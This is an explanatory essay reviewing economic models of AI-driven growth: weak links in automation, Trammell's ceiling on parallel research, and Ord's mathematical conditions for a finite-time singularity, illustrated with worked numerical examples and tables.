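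In one calibration, machines improve as they have in private business, so θ_L is 0.5, θ_K is 4.13 and s_K is about 0.36, which makes Φ about 0.95. With 1 percent population growth, economic growth rises toward 19 percent a year, but so slowly that it reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

In the other calibration, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, and Φ is 2.06. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030, is close to 10 percent by 2040, and reaches a singularity shortly before 2060. A simple equation with the same Φ and initial growth would explode after about 22 years instead of almost 40, and weak links account for much of the difference. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, there is no singularity, and growth ends up at the slow rate at which people improve.

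A Φ of 0.95 is very close to the knife edge, but revisions to the model show that this matters little for the coming decades. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti's calibrated values put the economy on the explosive side of the edge, and full automation led to infinite income after about two centuries, according to Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk from that February. By March, new estimates had moved the economy to the other side, but the predicted gain in income by 2060 fell only from 19 percent to 13 percent.

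#### A dispute about the pace of automation

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. But someone can accept weak links and still expect much faster growth. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post puts Jones's fastest scenario at 13 percent and attributes the gap to automation happening earlier than Jones considers.

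In Jones and Tonetti's model, when the capital share is stable, income per person grows at roughly the rate at which people improve, about 0.5 percent a year, plus x/(1 − ε), where x is the rate at which the remaining human tasks disappear. If the elasticity ε is 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year requires x to be about 21 percent a year. In their simulations, x starts at 1.7 percent in the private-business calibration and 4 percent in the computer one.

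By ChatGPT's count, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. If that share falls by 1.7 percent a year, the historical rate, it will take almost 80 years to reach 5 percent. At 4 percent a year it would take 33 years, and at 21 percent between six and seven. The model therefore predicts a long delay mostly because it uses past rates of automation. An AI system that could learn almost any office job would exceed those rates, though automating physical work would also require many capable robots. Past automation is weak evidence about such machines, but Bayesian Investor's forecast requires automation to proceed about 12 times as fast as it has historically.

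Davidson and colleagues' figure of six years differs for other reasons too. They use an elasticity of 1 instead of 0.3, and separate, much higher returns for software and chips. Jones and Tonetti's economy-wide bottlenecks also don't rule out a rapid improvement confined to software, which would hardly show up in GDP at first.

Rapidly improving AI systems could be dangerous even if GDP grows slowly. Jones points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers forward. Raising output requires strengthening nearly every link in the chain, but breaking just one can do great damage, for example if someone uses an AI system that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system.

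## Whether the growth equation holds for very large numbers of AI researchers

The models so far keep the exponents in the ideas production function the same however many researchers there are. In these models, extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, but enough of them can still make progress arbitrarily fast at any moment. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and a test kitchen would take a year to double its recipe book. The equation implies that 2.8 billion times as many cooks would double it in ten minutes, which is impossible if some of the new recipes are for cakes that take an hour to bake.

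The data on human research don't cover anything close to the very large numbers of researchers that AI could supply. In the American data behind the economy-wide estimate of r, research input rose about 30-fold in 66 years. Full automation could multiply research labour by much more than that in far less time, so an equation that fits the past well might still be badly wrong about an explosion.

### A ceiling on parallel research

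In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the equation fails at large numbers of researchers. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers using today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them into practice and test them, probably over several rounds.

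Better tools can raise this ceiling. For example, engineers with an accurate simulator of the production line could test many changes at once. But at any given moment, the ceiling limits how much research effort can be useful.

The argument rests on Romer's distinction between ideas and objects. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that do identical work produce only one set of ideas. Adding researchers, whether human or AI, speeds up progress only if they can divide the research into different tasks, work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

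Trammell identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. First, experiments contain steps that have to happen in order. In a training run, for example, some computations can't start until earlier ones finish, so a company with more chips can run more experiments at once but can't finish each one sooner without faster chips or some other advance. Second, AI researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and fit their work together.

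A company can't avoid these problems by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, the number of possible models would have about three trillion digits. Trammell calculates that, with today's storage technology, a structure that could hold them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

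### How fast the ceiling has to rise

Trammell calls anything that raises the ceiling "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI systems on one project. He assumes that either research input or the technology needed to use it all at once limits progress, whichever is scarcer.

His article describes the consequences in words, but we can write a simple version with the ideas production function. Let Z be the largest research input that can be useful at the same time. Then

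dA/dt = δ × min(L, Z)^λ × A^φ

where min(L, Z) is the smaller of L and Z. With AI researchers on a fixed number of chips, L is proportional to A. Suppose that each 1 percent improvement in technology raises the ceiling by ζ percent, so Z is proportional to A^ζ. If ζ is below 1, research input eventually outgrows the ceiling, and from then on

dA/dt ∝ A^(φ + ζλ)

Growth speeds up if φ + ζλ is above 1. For φ below 1, this is the same as ζ > 1/r.

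The table uses the earlier example with φ = 0.4 and λ = 1, so r is 1.67 and 1/r is 0.6. Software would initially double in a year, and research input starts exactly at the ceiling.

| ζ | What happens to growth | Years until software is 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | singularity after 3.6 years | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | singularity after 7.2 years | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | steady doubling every year | 10 |
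| 0.4 | fades | 21.5 |
| 0 | fades | about 150 |

These results match Trammell's three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs, but later. In the simple version, "faster than the frontier" must mean faster than research gets harder (ζ above 1/r). If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it rise forever.

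When r is below 1, software doesn't explode on fixed chips at any value of ζ. Trammell likewise says past estimates remain informative, since growth won't explode in his model if algorithms have improved more slowly than research input. But an estimate of r above 1 is no longer enough to show that growth will explode, because we also need to know how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell thinks it used to rise fast enough that a shortage of research input usually limited progress more than the ceiling did. If so, past data on research contain little information about the ceiling.

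Exponential growth at exactly ζ = 0.6 is another knife edge, but the ceiling might also rise for reasons unrelated to AI software, such as faster chips from outside the loop. If these raise it by x percent a year and ζ is below 1/r, software growth settles at

rx/(1 − rζ)

With ζ at 0.4 and x at 10 percent, software would grow by 50 percent a year. A model that explodes without the ceiling can therefore settle into steady growth over a range of values.

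*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a different ceiling, set by the research tasks that only people can do. More capable AI raises the ceiling, and more efficient AI supplies the labour needed to approach it. Growth eventually slows if either kind of progress is too weak, even if the other is very strong.

#### Why automation may raise the ceiling at once

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same knowledge as the old ones, and that they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. He therefore thinks the move from human to AI research could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together.

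Such a jump could matter a great deal even if the ceiling rose slowly afterwards. Suppose that ζ is 0.6, as in the steady case, but the ceiling starts at ten times research input. Research input doesn't reach the ceiling until software is about 320 times better, which takes 3.2 years. By then growth is ten times faster, and although the ceiling prevents a singularity, software keeps doubling every five weeks.

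But automation might use up this extra room immediately by adding a huge number of AI researchers at the start. The size of the jump matters only relative to the number of researchers added with it.

#### Progress without more researchers

The ceiling applies to the number of researchers, but AI systems could also become better researchers. Trammell mentions better "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try. He adds that AI systems, unlike people, presumably won't leave to found competing companies. He also says developers might eventually make copies whose thinking varies more than a human team's, though at present it varies much less. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

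*TasteVal* (2026) compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts. It measures an improvement in taste by how many times more computing power would bring the same gain in research, and estimates that this multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, using 4.6 points instead of about 8 raises the share of simulations with a "taste-only singularity" from 51 to 88 percent. In those simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of the boost to AI research come faster than the last.

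Better taste avoids Trammell's objection to ever larger numbers of researchers. But the 88 percent figure assumes that taste keeps improving at the same rate over the whole forecast, and that assumption also goes beyond the data.

#### An experiment on the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, then measure how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

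A larger group gets further and therefore meets harder problems, so the experiment has to separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty. It can do this by comparing how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same improvement. If 10 agents need 20 days and 100 agents need four, ten times as many agents work five times as fast, which gives a λ of about 0.7. If 1,000 agents also need four days, adding agents no longer speeds up the work.

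The paper behind Trammell's article also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If two improvements work independently, different people could have found them at the same time, but if one is useful only with the other, they probably had to come in sequence.

METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train the model as quickly as possible, and estimated that a further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. But this figure doesn't measure the limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress, because we can't tell from it whether ten people could have found the improvement ten times as fast as one.

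The largest models also take much longer to train than a small one like NanoGPT, so an experiment on NanoGPT would test coordination better than it would test the delays in frontier research. Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably bring a technological explosion, but he objects that the usual evidence, especially about timing, leaves out a parameter that hardly anyone has studied.

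### A test for a finite-time singularity

While Trammell questions how research effort enters the growth equation, Ord asks which equations can reach infinity at all. He replaces the power of A with any function f that stays positive:

dA/dt = f(A)

At level A, technology improves at the speed f(A), so a small improvement dA takes the time dA/f(A). To get the total time to infinity, add up these small times from the starting level A₀:

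t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, growth has a finite-time singularity at t*. Otherwise, technology is finite at every date.

If f(A) = A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example of ever faster computers, so the integral converges. The test gives a singularity when f(A) is A raised to any power above 1, which is why the earlier models reach a singularity whenever their growth keeps speeding up.

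If f(A) = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm and time is in years, the growth rate f(A)/A is log A. This rises without limit as A grows, so growth is superexponential. If A starts at 2, the solution is A = 2^(e^t), an exponential inside an exponential. The first doubling takes 0.69 years, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29, and the first n doublings together take log(n + 1) years. This total grows without limit as n increases, so technology never becomes infinite.

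Growth of this kind can be faster than growth towards a singularity for a long time. On the A log A path, technology is 1,000 times better after 2.4 years. In the example with φ = 0.4 and no ceiling, technology starts at the same growth rate and reaches a singularity after 3.6 years, but it takes 3.4 years to become 1,000 times better. (The comparison depends on starting at A = 2. The logarithm rises proportionally more slowly when A is already large.)

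### The knife edge depends on the family of equations

If f(A) is always a power of A, nothing lies between exponential growth and a singularity. Even A^1.001 gives a singularity. Functions such as A log A and A log A log log A fall in a narrow region between the two.

Exponential growth is already a knife-edge case among power laws. Ord argues that this region may seem even more improbable mostly because we assume a power law. A log A is not a power law, so picking an exponent at random never produces it. It becomes possible if we are also unsure which function is correct and give A log A some positive probability.

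Jones asked why φ should have one exact value. Ord extends this knife-edge critique by asking why the equation should contain a power of A at all. Dalgaard and Kreiner had used a similar argument to defend fully endogenous growth. But we need some reason to think the world might follow an equation before giving it a positive probability. Ord suggests that AI researchers might learn a little from each other, so that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. If A is that number, progress would be proportional to A log A. He concedes that duplicated work or harder problems could easily change this result.

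Aghion and colleagues' automated economy, in which growth accelerates without reaching a singularity, offers a better reason. Capital K there grows at the rate sA, where s is the share of output that the economy saves and technology A grows at a steady rate g. Because A grows exponentially, sA rises at the speed g × sA, which is g times the speed at which log K rises. So sA equals g log K plus a constant, and

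dK/dt = K(g log K + constant)

This is essentially Ord's A log A equation, with capital in place of technology. Assuming that output is exactly proportional to machines isn't arbitrary here, because anyone can copy a factory. The equation still assumes steady technological progress, but changing g doesn't change the kind of growth. Trammell's ceiling doesn't apply to copying factories, so this kind of explosion can occur even if the ceiling keeps research from accelerating.

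### Development cycles that take time

The growth equation also assumes that every improvement immediately helps with the next, but AI systems can't use an improvement until it is finished. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time, and for AI development it might be months.

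Suppose each cycle takes three months and squares the level of technology, A. If A starts at 2, it reaches 65,536 after one year and has 78 digits after two. The growth rate rises without limit, but A is finite at every date, because only four cycles fit into each year and each one starts and ends with a finite number. An even stronger effect per cycle wouldn't change this.

The result also holds if technology improves continuously but each improvement takes, say, three months to affect research. Progress over the next three months then depends only on technology that existed during the past three, which was finite. The same argument applies to every three-month period after that, so a singularity never occurs.

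If the cycles take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. Even if each cycle adds only 1 to A, technology passes every finite level before the two years are over. But this condition is demanding. If A starts at 1, it reaches only 21 after 20 cycles, and the twentieth cycle has to take about one minute.

Ord proves that a singularity in this model requires two things:

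- The lengths of all the cycles must add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the cycles must add up to infinity.

A singularity requires both conditions. If cycles last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, for example, they get shorter too slowly. Their total length grows without limit, so no singularity occurs, however much technology grows in each cycle.

Shrinking doubling times don't prove a singularity. In the example with three-month cycles, A doubles more times each cycle, so its average doubling time falls towards zero. The same caution applies to the "taste-only singularity" in *TasteVal*, a term for doublings that keep getting faster.

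#### How short a cycle can become

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops are slow. Developing a new way to print chips can take decades, and developing a better method of training a model may take months. An AI system could redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but the gains would probably run out quickly without changes to the model itself.

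If generation time has a lower limit and each cycle improves technology by the same percentage, growth speeds up until it reaches a fast exponential rate. For example, if each three-month cycle brings a 20 percent improvement, technology roughly doubles every year. If automation shortens the cycle to one week, technology improves about 13,000-fold a year.

Ord considers it quite plausible that AI progress will start at the exponential rate set by human research, accelerate as AI systems shorten the cycle, and then continue at a much higher exponential rate until technology approaches some upper limit and growth fades.

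Trammell's sequential steps are one reason to expect a lower limit on generation time. More copies can run more experiments during a cycle, but they can't make the cycle shorter than its longest chain of dependent steps. A faster chip could speed up those steps, but designing and manufacturing it would take its own cycle.

### Whether infinity matters

Someone worried about an AI explosion could reply that a very large finite rise would matter just as much as an infinite one. Ord's examples support this. In one, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, which never produces a singularity. In another, the nth cycle takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A, which produces a singularity after about 101 years.

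If A starts at 1 in both cases, it reaches a number with 620 digits in 25 months on the path without a singularity, but gains only about 70 in 50 years on the path with one. A singularity is therefore neither necessary for an extreme explosion nor a sign that one will come soon.

Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even if automation only sped it up tenfold, so that each year brought a decade of progress at the old pace. His argument is strong evidence against a literal singularity in research, but little evidence against a thousandfold improvement. To rule that out, a sceptic would have to show that development cycles can't get much shorter, that gains per cycle will shrink, or that technology is already near its limits.

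#### What becomes infinite

Solow objected to a growth model because it implied infinite output, but Ord doubts that anyone working on AI explosions expects a literal infinity. If A is the number of AI researchers that a chip can run, A could be infinite only if thinking used no computation.

Some other measures can become infinite without anything impossible happening. For example, an AI system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite if it stops making mistakes on a given set of tasks, even though its success rate has only reached 100 percent. The system might still be unable to do other tasks that people find easy. Ord points out that the widely used measure of how long a task AI systems can complete has much the same property.

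The choice of scale also affects whether growth looks superexponential. If A = 2^(e^t), A grows superexponentially but its logarithm grows only exponentially. But if A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm, so Ord's test for a singularity gives the same result on both scales.

#### Ceilings on capability

Ord points out that Jones's equation has no upper limit on technology only because it uses a power law, and that other equations easily produce one. He lists several places where progress in AI might stop:

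- Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and some events would remain too chaotic to predict.
- The solar system has only one star's worth of energy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall far short of what other designs could achieve.
- Training data lack much of what people know but never put into words.
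- The first self-improving systems may have flaws that stop them well before any of these limits.

An explosion might therefore end far below the greatest possible intelligence, and different explosions might end at different levels.

Such a ceiling could be almost invisible in advance. Ord models it by subtracting a term that starts small and grows with technology:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

where K is a constant. Technology stops improving when f(A) reaches K. Suppose that f(A) is proportional to A^1.4 and the ceiling is a million times the starting level. When technology is already 1,000 times better than at the start, the ceiling has slowed progress by only 0.006 percent. At half the ceiling, it has slowed progress by 38 percent.

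### What returns over a finite period can show

Even perfect measurements up to today can't establish whether growth will reach a singularity. Ord's integral runs to infinity, so it depends on levels of technology that nobody has observed. Returns can be weak at one level and strong at a later one, or the reverse. Ord therefore treats measured returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion. He would also look at whether returns are rising or falling and how far companies can shorten their development cycles. He suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

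Accelerating growth alone does not show that a singularity is coming. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure follows the curve e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and never becomes infinite. It would still grow by a factor of about 1,300 in one year and three trillion in two.

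For most practical purposes, we can stop Ord's integral at a finite level of technology. The time until technology is 1,000 times better is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to 1,000A₀. Computing it still requires forecasting future returns, but only over a thousandfold range.

Suppose again that φ is 0.4, λ is 1 and AI researchers on fixed chips initially double software efficiency in a year. We observe software until it is ten times better, after 2.2 years, and find that it has followed the equation exactly. Here are three ways it could continue:

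| After software is ten times better | Singularity? | Years from the start until it is 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| growth keeps speeding up as before | yes | 3.4 |
| growth stays at the rate it has reached | no | 4.8 |
| growth slows as it would if no more AI researchers were useful | no | 16 |

All three cases have the same data up to that point. The paths in the first two rows have entirely different limits but reach a thousandfold improvement only 17 months apart. Neither the steady path nor the path in the last row has a singularity, but the path in the last row takes more than 11 years longer to reach that improvement.
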